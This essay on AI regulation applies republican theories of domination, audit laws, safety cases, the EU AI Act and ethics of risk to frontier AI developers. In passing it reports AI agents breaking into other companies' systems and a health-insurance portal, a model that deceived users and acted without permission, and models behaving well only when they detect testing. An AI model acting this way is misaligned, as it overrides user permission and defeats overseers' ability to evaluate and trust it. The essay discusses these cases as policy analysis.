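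Suppose two retired workers each receive $2,000 a month for life. One has a contract. The other's former employer owes him nothing but sends the money because she is fond of him, and she will never stop. Most people would rather have the contract, even if they were certain of the money either way. The worker without a contract has no right to the money he lives on, and he may feel he should be careful what he says to her.

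Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this kind of dependence domination. The word comes from the Latin *dominus*, the master of a slave. A slave with a benevolent master may do as he likes for years, but only because the master lets him. Similarly, an employer who could fire a worker for her political views may let her speak freely at election time. In Pettit's terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

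Pettit says that someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They interfere if they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They can replace an option just by making it riskier. For example, if a company knowingly released a model that made it much easier to rob bank accounts, people who used to bank online safely would be left with a riskier option. Pettit doesn't discuss AI, but his definition seems to cover this case.

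He thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens people's basic liberties. These are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, moving house and making contracts. A company's decision to release a model that can shut down hospitals might threaten these liberties, but a decision about how cheerful its chatbot should be doesn't. On this view, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

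A nurse in the country with the accord depends on the companies' restraint and can do little if she doubts it. The auditors report to the companies' directors. She has no right to read their reports, and she couldn't ask a court to order a replacement if a company dismissed its auditor. In the other country, the company must undergo the audit, and a nurse can vote on who writes and enforces the rules. Pettit would therefore say that the people whose safety is at stake lack control in the first country, even though both countries are equally safe.

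A supporter of the accord could find some support in Pettit's own theory. He accepts that people don't always need legal protection, because social norms and the fear of losing others' esteem can be enough to stop the powerful from using some of their powers. If a company would face ruin for breaking a "morally binding" promise, perhaps it can't break that promise at will. Later in the same paper, though, he calls law both necessary and sufficient for preventing domination among citizens. The two claims are consistent only if he means that law must define people's basic liberties, while norms can sometimes help to defend them. Even then, the accord is a weak case for relying on norms, because it is only a few months old and the companies will write the standards they are supposed to follow.

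A deeper objection is that power matters only because people might use it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, argue that a master reduces a slave's freedom to the extent that he is likely to interfere. Pettit thinks that living under someone's power should concern you both because they might use it and because they have it. The example of the two countries removes the first reason, leaving the question of whether the second matters on its own. The pensions suggest that it does, though it may not matter much. If the statute led to even one extra death a year, perhaps because it kept safety staff busy with paperwork, many people would choose the accord.

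### What companies know, and what they might build

In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2023), Jonne Maas applies the republican idea to AI. People affected by a machine-learning system depend on those who build and use it, and Maas argues that this dependence amounts to domination when nobody can hold the powerful side to account. Maas proposes external audits, among other remedies, and the accord also provides for them. But an audit gives the affected people control only if they, or someone who answers to them, can act on what the auditor finds.

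Domination covers only some of the dangers of AI. On Pettit's account, an agent has the power to interfere only if it knows that it has the means. So a developer that doesn't know its model can break into banks doesn't dominate the banks' customers, though it may well put them in more danger than a developer that has tested its model and restricted access to it. Pettit also mentions people who can act with "negligent indifference" to others' interests, which might include a developer that chose not to check what its model could do, but wouldn't include one that checked carefully and missed something.

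Domination also doesn't cover a power that nobody has yet. Pettit distinguishes being under the power of someone who can interfere with you now from the possibility of someone gaining that power later. If a laboratory might build a model in 2029 that could disable an electrical grid, people have reason to worry in proportion to how likely that is, but the laboratory doesn't yet dominate them with it. Much of the case for regulating frontier developers concerns such future models. There, a republican has to rely on something close to expected harm, or argue that people need institutions in place before anyone has the power.

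### Subjection or inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. As Pettit reports his view, the real complaint is about ranking below another person in a social hierarchy, which Kolodny calls subordination, rather than being exposed to that person's will. You might be subordinate to someone who has power over you, who has more power than you over third parties, or who gets more respect than you for no good reason. Subordination matters less when it is brief, easy to escape or limited to one part of life. A football referee, for instance, can order players off the pitch, but only during a match and under rules that apply to both teams.

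Kolodny objects that if exposure to another's power were the problem, nobody could avoid it. Your neighbours could take your house if enough of them joined together. A state could stop them, but then the state could take your house. And if the people as a whole could stop the state, they could take your house instead. By this reasoning, a statute on AI would not cure domination, because it would only add another body that could harm you.

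Pettit replies that neighbours who might one day form a gang are not yet a gang. In his example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each knows the others would help drive the newcomer out. If none of them knows this, the newcomer is in danger, but no group has power over the newcomer yet. This seems a good answer to the claim that everyone dominates everyone. It also makes AI companies a fairly easy case, because each already has executives who can make decisions and staff who will carry them out.

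Kolodny's theory is more persuasive about who wrote the accord. He thinks that only individual people can outrank one another, so you can't be inferior to OpenAI, but you might be inferior to the people who run it. He also thinks that officials with power over you need not be your superiors if, among other things, you have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how they use it. In that case, as Pettit quotes him, "there's no one to whom I can point" as having had more influence. An American who dislikes the accord can point to the six executives who agreed its terms with the president at the White House, and whose companies will go on setting the standards at private meetings.

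His theory is less persuasive about people who don't know what is happening to them. On Pettit's reading, the people involved have to be aware of the subordination, for example because one of them fears the other or welcomes being feared. The Australians whose health-insurance portal OpenAI's agents entered had no such relationship with anyone at OpenAI, and for months not even their government knew about it. Yet throughout those months their privacy depended on how carefully OpenAI chose to run its agents. If they have a complaint beyond the harm, it is better described as a complaint about dependence than about rank.

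The theories also disagree about how much good intentions can fix. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to wish her well and regret his power. Amodei, who has called for government authority to block unsafe models, might be a little like a Torvald who campaigns to change the marriage laws, but on the republican view Nora is no freer until the campaign succeeds.

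Pettit concludes that law is neither necessary nor sufficient for ending subordination, though he grants that it would help and that Kolodny wants the state to protect wives and workers. This may be a little uncharitable to Kolodny. He could reply, without giving up his theory, that a husband who could take back command tomorrow arguably still outranks his wife, however much he regrets having that power.

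### Moving the power to the state

Even if companies dominate the public, a statute might only replace one master with a stronger one. The state can imprison people, which no AI company can do, and leaving a country is much harder than canceling a subscription. A regulator that can block any model has power over everyone who would have used it, as well as over the developer.

Pettit warns that a state might force people to stay within its borders, treat similar people differently, or impose whatever laws its rulers like. The most obvious risk with an AI regulator is unequal treatment. An official might block one company's model and approve a rival's with the same test results because the rival had been friendlier to the president. The usual protections are laws that apply to everyone, courts that don't answer to the official, and a separation of powers that lets one part of government check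 another. Citizens also need elections and the freedom to challenge decisions in court, in the media and on the streets.

He suggests that these institutions protect individuals well enough if they pass what he calls the tough-luck test. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to your house. You will probably hate the decision, but you should have good reason to think it went against you because of bad luck, not officials' ill will. A developer can think the same if its model fails a published test that every other developer also has to take, but not if it is refused a licence because its chief executive criticised the president and its model would otherwise have passed.

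Kolodny, drawing on Thomas Simpson, objects that a people strong enough to control the state would dominate each of its own members. Pettit answers that the people are more like a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting out a government or taking it to court. A government, by contrast, can form new plans for new situations. He borrows a comparison with drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

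Kolodny thinks the people would need no such plan, since they could just stop protecting someone and let the state do the rest. Pettit replies that the people can't do this as a team, because no ready-made plan tells each of them how to stop. This seems to overlook countries where voters can remove a constitutional protection by referendum. A referendum is such a plan, and a majority could use it against an unpopular minority. Pettit admits that the people might come to persecute some group, but he treats this as a possibility to guard against, not a power they already have. Pettit's reply shows that popular control need not produce a new master, though in a particular country it still might.

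A national law also gives control only to that country's citizens. If Congress passed a licensing law, Americans would gain some say over how OpenAI runs its agents, but Australians would depend on American voters as well as on OpenAI. However democratic the law was, people abroad who are exposed to American AI companies would still lack the kind of control that Pettit thinks they need. To get it, Australians would need a treaty or a law of their own that OpenAI had to obey.

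### California and Illinois

Some states have tried an approach between self-policing and a public regulator, in which private firms do the auditing and the state sets rules for it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws of this kind, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry couldn't be left to "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, though the article's headline is easy to misread that way. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as a voluntary framework.

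SB 813 mainly sets standards for auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they will use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge those companies market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place will be relevant but not conclusive.

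AB 1405 sets minimum rules for a wider group of auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell "covered" audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

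Illinois's law, SB 315, requires developers to undergo yearly outside audits, while California's two laws regulate the auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given companies more legal protection and the state a larger role. One early version would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Legislators also considered a public commission on AI safety. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version in which auditors could assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to McNerney that amendments of 24 August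 had removed the commission and the instructions for the state to develop safety standards.

The trade group welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill. It argued that if courts may consider whether a company had an audit, companies will feel pressure to buy one, so the audits won't be truly voluntary. It also complained that the bill didn't require auditors to have a minimum amount of experience or independently validated methods. People who want much stricter regulation could make that second complaint too. Without the commission and its standards, the state will decide who is competent to judge a model's safety, but not how safe a model has to be.

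### Competing regulators

Two proposals would give private bodies a larger role. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let the government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Early versions of SB 813 offered similar protection in exchange for certification.

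In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose making participation compulsory. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the scheme would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

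The case for these schemes is instrumental. A private regulator can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, so it may attract people who understand the models. When a new model makes a test useless, a private regulator can rewrite the test in a week, whereas a public agency might need a year of notices and hearings. If one private regulator finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour, its rivals will have to copy it or lose business.

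But a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the companies that issued risky mortgage securities also paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by checking the private regulators' results. That could work for common harms such as fraud, where a bad regulator would soon have a bad record. It is much less promising for catastrophes. Suppose that each year the clients of a careful regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the clients of a lax one have a 1% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% under the careful regulator (0.995¹⁰) and about 90% under the lax one (0.99¹⁰), so a clean record would barely help the government distinguish between them.

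Officials would have to examine near misses and the quality of the tests, which takes expertise that was supposed to be easier to find in private firms. Supervising five regulators would take fewer experts than testing 50 models, so the scheme might still be worthwhile, but the government would need some experts of its own. Certification under Ball's proposal would also reduce developers' fear of lawsuits, so it would improve safety overall only if it added more safety than that fear had provided.

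### Decisions that only officials may make

Some philosophers think that certain decisions would lose their authority if private bodies made them, even if private regulators did exactly as well as a public agency. In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political theorist Chiara Cordelli, who draws on Kant, considers the private organisations that now run prisons and distribute welfare on governments' behalf. No set of instructions covers every case, so these organisations have to use their own judgement, and when they do, they change what other people may do or are entitled to. Cordelli argues that a government can't make this rightful just by signing a contract, and that widespread privatisation returns people to something like the dependence on private choices that the state was supposed to end.

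Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel make a different argument in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). They think some acts, above all punishment, count as the state's own only if public officials perform them. An official is part of a practice in which politicians can keep guiding and correcting her, and she defers to the public's view of what should happen even when she disagrees. A private guard who imposed the same sentence because he had concluded that the prisoner deserved it would be acting on his own judgement, so the punishment wouldn't come from the public. By the same reasoning, a private regulator could not fine an AI company in the public's name, even if a court would have set the same fine.

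The law professor Alexander Volokh doubts that the difference between officials and contractors matters so much. In *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction* (2012), he points out that both are private people whom the government pays to do a job. A contract can require a contractor to obey, and a civil servant can quietly ignore a minister. Dorfman and Harel could answer that the difference lies in how the work is organised and whether politicians can really step in while it is under way. That seems right, but it means a contractor under close public supervision might count as public, and an agency that nobody could influence might not.

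### Tyres and viruses

On any of these views, it should matter how much an auditor decides. British drivers take their cars to private garages for a yearly safety test, which a car fails if its tyre tread is less than 1.6 millimetres deep. Few drivers would say that the mechanic governs them, because a public rule sets the minimum depth and they can appeal if he measures it wrongly. They would have a better complaint if each garage chose its own minimum. Pettit gives a similar example of lifeguards hired by a local council. The lifeguards don't dominate anyone by carrying out agreed plans for rescuing swimmers, but they would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

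An auditor needs little judgement to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its monitoring switched on and reported an incident on time. Other checks require much more judgement. To decide whether a model would give an amateur serious help in making a virus, someone has to choose the tasks, how much effort the testers put in, and what score counts as serious help. These choices settle much of what "safe" means, and the science is so young that few public standards exist to settle them in advance.

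SB 813 leaves these choices largely to the auditors, since applicants propose their own methods. Even so, the bill isn't a clear target for Cordelli's argument, because nobody has to hire these auditors and their reports don't take away anyone's rights. A court still decides whether the developer is liable. The argument would have been much stronger against the early version in which certification was a defence. A person injured by a certified model could then have lost her claim because a private firm, using tests of its own choosing, had judged the model safe enough. Ball's proposal is open to the same objection, at least for injuries caused by a customer's misuse.

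Hadfield and Clark's scheme is harder to classify. The government would set the results it wanted, so the public would decide how much risk was acceptable. But private regulators would write the binding rules for achieving those results, which would give them far more discretion than a mechanic who measures tyres. An agency could reduce this discretion by publishing the detailed rules itself, but the scheme would then lose most of the speed meant to justify it.

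Under the federal FRONTIER bill, private checkers could not block a model themselves, so that important decision would stay public. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois raise a different problem. If an auditor checks a company only against the company's own safety framework, the company sets the standard, rather than the auditor or the public. An honest auditor could confirm every year that a company had followed a very weak framework. The accord has the same problem, because its auditors will check whether each company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

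A legislature could try to keep the private regulators' speed while leaving the final decision to a public agency. It could let an auditor start using a new test at once, require the agency to review the test in public within 90 days, and let the agency replace it. Until the agency finished its review, a private firm would be setting the standard. That seems tolerable if the firm could at most delay a release by a few weeks. It would be much harder to accept if passing the test also prevented people from suing over a model that later injured them.

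## Safety cases and the risk imposed on people who have not consented

In a safety case, a company must argue that its model is acceptably safe, and a regulator that finds the argument unconvincing can keep the model off the market. This should work better than an outside audit that only checks whether the company followed its own rules, because such an audit doesn't make a model safe if the rules are weak, whereas a safety case requires the company to defend the rules too. But someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and hardly anyone who would bear the risk from a frontier model has agreed to it.

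### How an enforced safety case works

In 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to show a regulator how they controlled such dangers. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992, so a company may not run an offshore platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use the same method for AI models. In the paper's account, a safety case starts with an objective for how safe the model has to be. The rest of the case consists of an argument that the model meets the objective, evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Someone other than the developer reviews the case before a decision-maker, such as a regulator, accepts or rejects it.

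Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give an amateur serious help in making a virus. As evidence, it offers a trial in which 50 amateurs who used the model did no better than 50 who didn't. The developer also has to explain why this result supports the claim. A reviewer might object that the volunteers had one afternoon, whereas a terrorist could spend a year on the task, or that a user could retrain the model to be more helpful. If the developer has no good answer, its safety case fails, although nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

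This is why a safety case requires more than a list of tests. A developer can run every test on the list without explaining why passing them would show that the model is safe. Likewise, Buhl and colleagues think a developer could base its case on its own safety framework, but only if it also explained why a model that complied with the framework would be safe enough.

Safety cases can still fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments, but a company has little reason to make its argument defensible if nobody will challenge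 it. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Safety cases for AI models also face a problem that those for oil platforms don't. The easiest way to argue that a weak model is safe is to show that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. After July 2026, OpenAI could not credibly claim that its agents were unable to break into other companies. For more capable models, a developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to establish this reliably. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) adds that a model may behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. The tests are meant partly to find out whether the model is deceptive, but the developer can't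 trust their results without already knowing that the model isn't deceiving the testers.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI came to support safety cases for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and a system that automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

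By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI had already shown in September that it would sometimes withhold a model, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model had deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and had gone ahead with tasks without permission. He doubted that OpenAI's safety-case proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if fully carried out.

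The reviewers, however, all belong to OpenAI. A group of staff may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees the process. If the committee accepted a weak argument, nobody outside OpenAI could overrule it on that ground alone.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to an enforced safety case than any American law in force. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, seriously affecting areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The developer must evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

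The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drew up for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a signatory must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, leave a margin for error, and not proceed if the risk is higher.

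The signatory also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This is very nearly a safety case, since it contains a claim, an argument, evidence and a scope. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model.

But the developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's answer before releasing a model. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and the Office can object later. So the developer has to explain itself, but it is up to the regulator to stop a release. An internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face can also take place before any such report is due. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company approaches its duties under EU and Californian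 law, does extend some of its risk assessment to internal use, to cover the risk that a model might get round human oversight.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can now demand documents from developers, test their models, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

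The code also leaves the most important choice to each signatory, which writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's view of whether they are appropriate. A regulator that wanted to write the criteria itself would need a way to choose them.

### Three ways to set the limit

In 2018 Google was testing self-driving taxis in Chandler, Arizona. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, recount that one of the cars nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and that his family objected that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the company's "beta test".

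If the aim is to minimise expected harm, net of cost, the family's consent doesn't matter in itself. The case for the trials depends on whether they would save more lives than they take, and on the other gains and losses counted in the earlier calculation about licensing. On a second approach, people have a right not to face serious risks without their consent, so the company needed the family's agreement or some very good reason to go ahead without it.

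Contractualists take a third approach. They ask whether each person affected could reasonably accept the rule under which the company acted. The family might reasonably accept trials with a trained driver ready to brake, since safer roads would benefit them too, and reasonably reject trials without one. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a contractualist account by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who considers a drunk driver speeding past you without hitting you. Kumar thinks the driver has wronged you, because you were entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within limits you could reasonably agree to. (Maheshwari and Nyholm's own explanation is domination.)

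The contractualist approach seems the most attractive of the three, but it depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. The right to refuse is clearer, but taken literally it would rule out all driving.

### Risks that need permission

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to make such a right workable. He first asks how a risk can violate anyone's rights if no harm follows. Suppose Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger. But Smith had to assume it might be loaded, and Steigleder thinks that is enough to make the act wrong, even if Jones never notices. On this view, a developer that released an unchecked model would resemble Smith, even if the model later turned out to be harmless. The comparison would be harder to make for a developer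 that had tested its model as carefully as any regulator would.

A ban on all risky acts would go too far, because it would restrict people's freedom for the sake of preventing harms that usually never happen. Steigleder therefore holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He distinguishes F-risks, or risks to freedom, from W-risks, or risks to well-being. A general ban on F-risks would restrict people's freedom too much, while the law may not generally permit W-risks, because that would leave the people exposed to them with too little protection.

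Most everyday risks are of the permitted kind. You may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book, since you probably won't spill any and can buy another copy if you do. You may not do so if the book is a signed first edition. Steigleder also treats careful driving as an F-risk, even though a car can kill, because a driver who pays attention and follows the traffic rules can be sufficiently sure of not hitting anyone. A drunk driver lacks the control to be sure of this, so his driving is a W-risk.

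A developer could use its safety case to argue that it controls its model as a good driver controls a car, but this would not be enough for a model that could harm a great many people at once. Steigleder counts such risks as W-risks even if they appear controllable, and anyone who wants to impose them needs a special justification. So by default, a developer may not release a potentially catastrophic model, which fits the burden of proof in a safety case.

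Steigleder accepts three justifications for imposing a W-risk. The first is the direct, informed and voluntary consent of the people at risk. The second is an emergency in which someone's more important right takes priority, as when a good chance of saving many people justifies a small risk to others. The third is that the risk comes from a lasting practice that protects people from greater dangers than it creates. For example, the power grid and modern industry are dangerous, but life without them would probably be more dangerous.

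AI companies would have to rely mainly on that last justification, which sets quite strict conditions. Everyone exposed to the practice must end up with better protection of their rights than they would have without it, and making other people richer or safer isn't enough. The state must also help those who suffer when things go wrong. A model that greatly sped up vaccine research might qualify, but one that mainly wrote better advertisements would have more trouble. Its developer could still point out that Steigleder counts economic growth among the things that protect people's rights.

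### Asking eight billion people

Häggström compares Sam Altman's release of a new model to a taxi driver's choice at a bridge that has just begun to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström believes the release might put at risk.

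Asking everyone for consent would not work either. If each person could veto a model, one refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Without such a veto, some people will bear a risk they refused. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit decisions on this scale. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks nothing like this has happened so far.

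An election could give a government authority to decide, but it isn't consent in Steigleder's sense. People who voted against the winning party haven't agreed to the risk, and neither have children or people in other countries. If Americans voted to let a company risk everyone's life, a farmer in Kenya could fairly object that she had no say. A vote is much better than a company's private decision, but the risk would still need some other justification for people who were outvoted or couldn't vote.

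Häggström also doubts that any fixed limit would work if regulators applied it to one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would tolerate a chance of up to 2% that AI development causes human extinction, partly because advanced AI might save us from other disasters. If a regulator accepted a separate 2% risk from each new release, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). Even with a limit of one in a million per model, the total risk from 200 models would be about one in 5,000. A sensible standard would therefore limit the total risk from the whole industry, and the regulator would have to divide that total between companies, which a safety case for one model can't do.

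### Forbidding a risk and paying for it

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people should be free to do dangerous things as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. He thought this would leave the public living in fear. You would probably be afraid of someone who was free to break your arm, even if you knew he would pay your medical bills and a generous sum on top. A society may therefore forbid some dangerous acts instead of waiting to compensate the victims.

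Nozick found it much harder to say which risks were large enough to forbid. If any act whose expected harm was above a set limit were forbidden, people who believe in natural rights would have to put that limit below a penny, because they think stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, that limit would also forbid any act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, which would rule out nearly everything people do.

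Nozick's best-known suggestion is that the people who gain safety from a ban must compensate some of the people it restricts. Suppose the law forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel. He might never have hurt anyone, and in many places it is hard to live without a car, so Nozick thinks those made safer by the ban must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on other people, because that isn't an ordinary activity that people need.

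A frontier developer doesn't fit either example perfectly. Few companies release models of this kind, and a company forbidden to release one may still sell its older models, so Nozick's principle probably wouldn't entitle it to compensation for lost profits. A researcher whom the law forbade to run an open model on her own computer might have a better claim, if ordinary scientific work had come to depend on such models. Compensating her would also make the public bear some of the loss that its caution causes, which a regulator might overlook if it could refuse models without paying compensation.

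### Stricter than cost-benefit analysis

The law professor Gregory Keating defends safety rules that demand more precaution than a cost-benefit calculation would. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), he discusses two kinds of rule in American law. One requires safety, meaning that no significant risk remains. The other requires companies to reduce significant risks as far as is feasible, meaning as far as they can without making the activity unviable. The Supreme Court read the workplace safety law the second way in 1981, when it held that the government could protect textile workers from cotton dust without showing that the benefits exceeded the costs.

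In the earlier invented example, with a 0.2% chance of $50 billion in harm, the precautions were worth $40 million but cost $50 million, so they failed the cost-benefit test. If most of that harm would be deaths, a feasibility rule would require the precautions anyway, because an industry with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford them.

Keating's reasoning is close to contractualism. If the company passed the whole $50 million on to 100 million customers, each would pay 50 cents. Someone who might die without the precautions has a much stronger complaint than any of these customers, and the customers' complaints don't add up to something as serious as a death. Death is also irreparable, whereas the company can make back the money.

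One objection is that $50 million could buy more safety elsewhere. If the same money would prevent ten deaths in hospitals but only four through AI precautions, the rule seems to lead to six more deaths. Keating could answer that the company wouldn't have given the money to hospitals. That is usually true, but the answer wouldn't work for a government spending its own budget. Feasibility also depends on how rich an industry is, so a profitable and fairly safe industry might have to spend a lot to remove a small danger, while a poor and dangerous one could stop much earlier. The rule seems best suited to activities like frontier AI, where companies can afford extensive precautions and many of the people at risk aren't their customers.

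### Eight thousand expected deaths

Suppose a regulator has to judge two models with the same benefits. One would expose each of the world's eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone but would otherwise harm nobody.

| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
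| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

With the separate risks, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. Most people would probably think the two models are very different, but they might disagree about which is worse.

A calculation that only counts expected deaths gives the same result for both risks. Also counting the people who would never be born if everyone died makes the shared risk far worse. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is equivalent to ten billion deaths. Häggström prefers not to rely on this argument, because people dispute whether possible future lives count in this way, and he thinks the danger to those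 alive now is reason enough to act. He is also wary of calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He would give the figure of 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he doesn't think it proves by itself that taking the risk is wrong.

A simple right to refuse doesn't separate the two models either, because everyone faces the same chance of death in both and nobody has agreed to it. Judged by how many people each model is likely to kill, the separate risks look worse, since they will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, while the shared risk will probably kill no one. That may be the right way to compare two much smaller disasters, but it seems a strange reason to prefer a risk of killing everyone.

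Steigleder can distinguish the separate risks from the shared one. The separate risks are W-risks because some deaths are practically certain, so one can't say the harm normally doesn't happen. The shared risk is a W-risk because it is catastrophic, and he thinks catastrophic risks call for special precaution, even if that means doing rather too much. His conditions suggest another difference. He allows a society to run some W-risks if it helps the victims. Governments could still support the families and change the law after 8,000 deaths, but nobody could do either if everyone had died.

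A contractualist who compares only each person's risk of death will also find the two models equal, but people care about more than their own survival. With the separate risks, a mother of two has about a two-in-a-million chance of losing a child, but if she dies herself, her children will almost certainly live on. With the shared risk, her death would mean that they died too, along with everyone who might have remembered her or carried on her work. She could reasonably object more strongly to the shared risk, and so could nearly everyone else. This explanation seems better than one based only on future people, because it appeals to what those at risk would themselves lose.

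Keating's safe-level rule might permit both models. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand risk of death could well be significant and that a one-in-a-billion risk clearly was not. A one-in-a-million risk falls between the two, and regulators often treat it as negligible. A rule based only on the risk to each person could therefore treat 8,000 deaths, or a chance of extinction, as insignificant.

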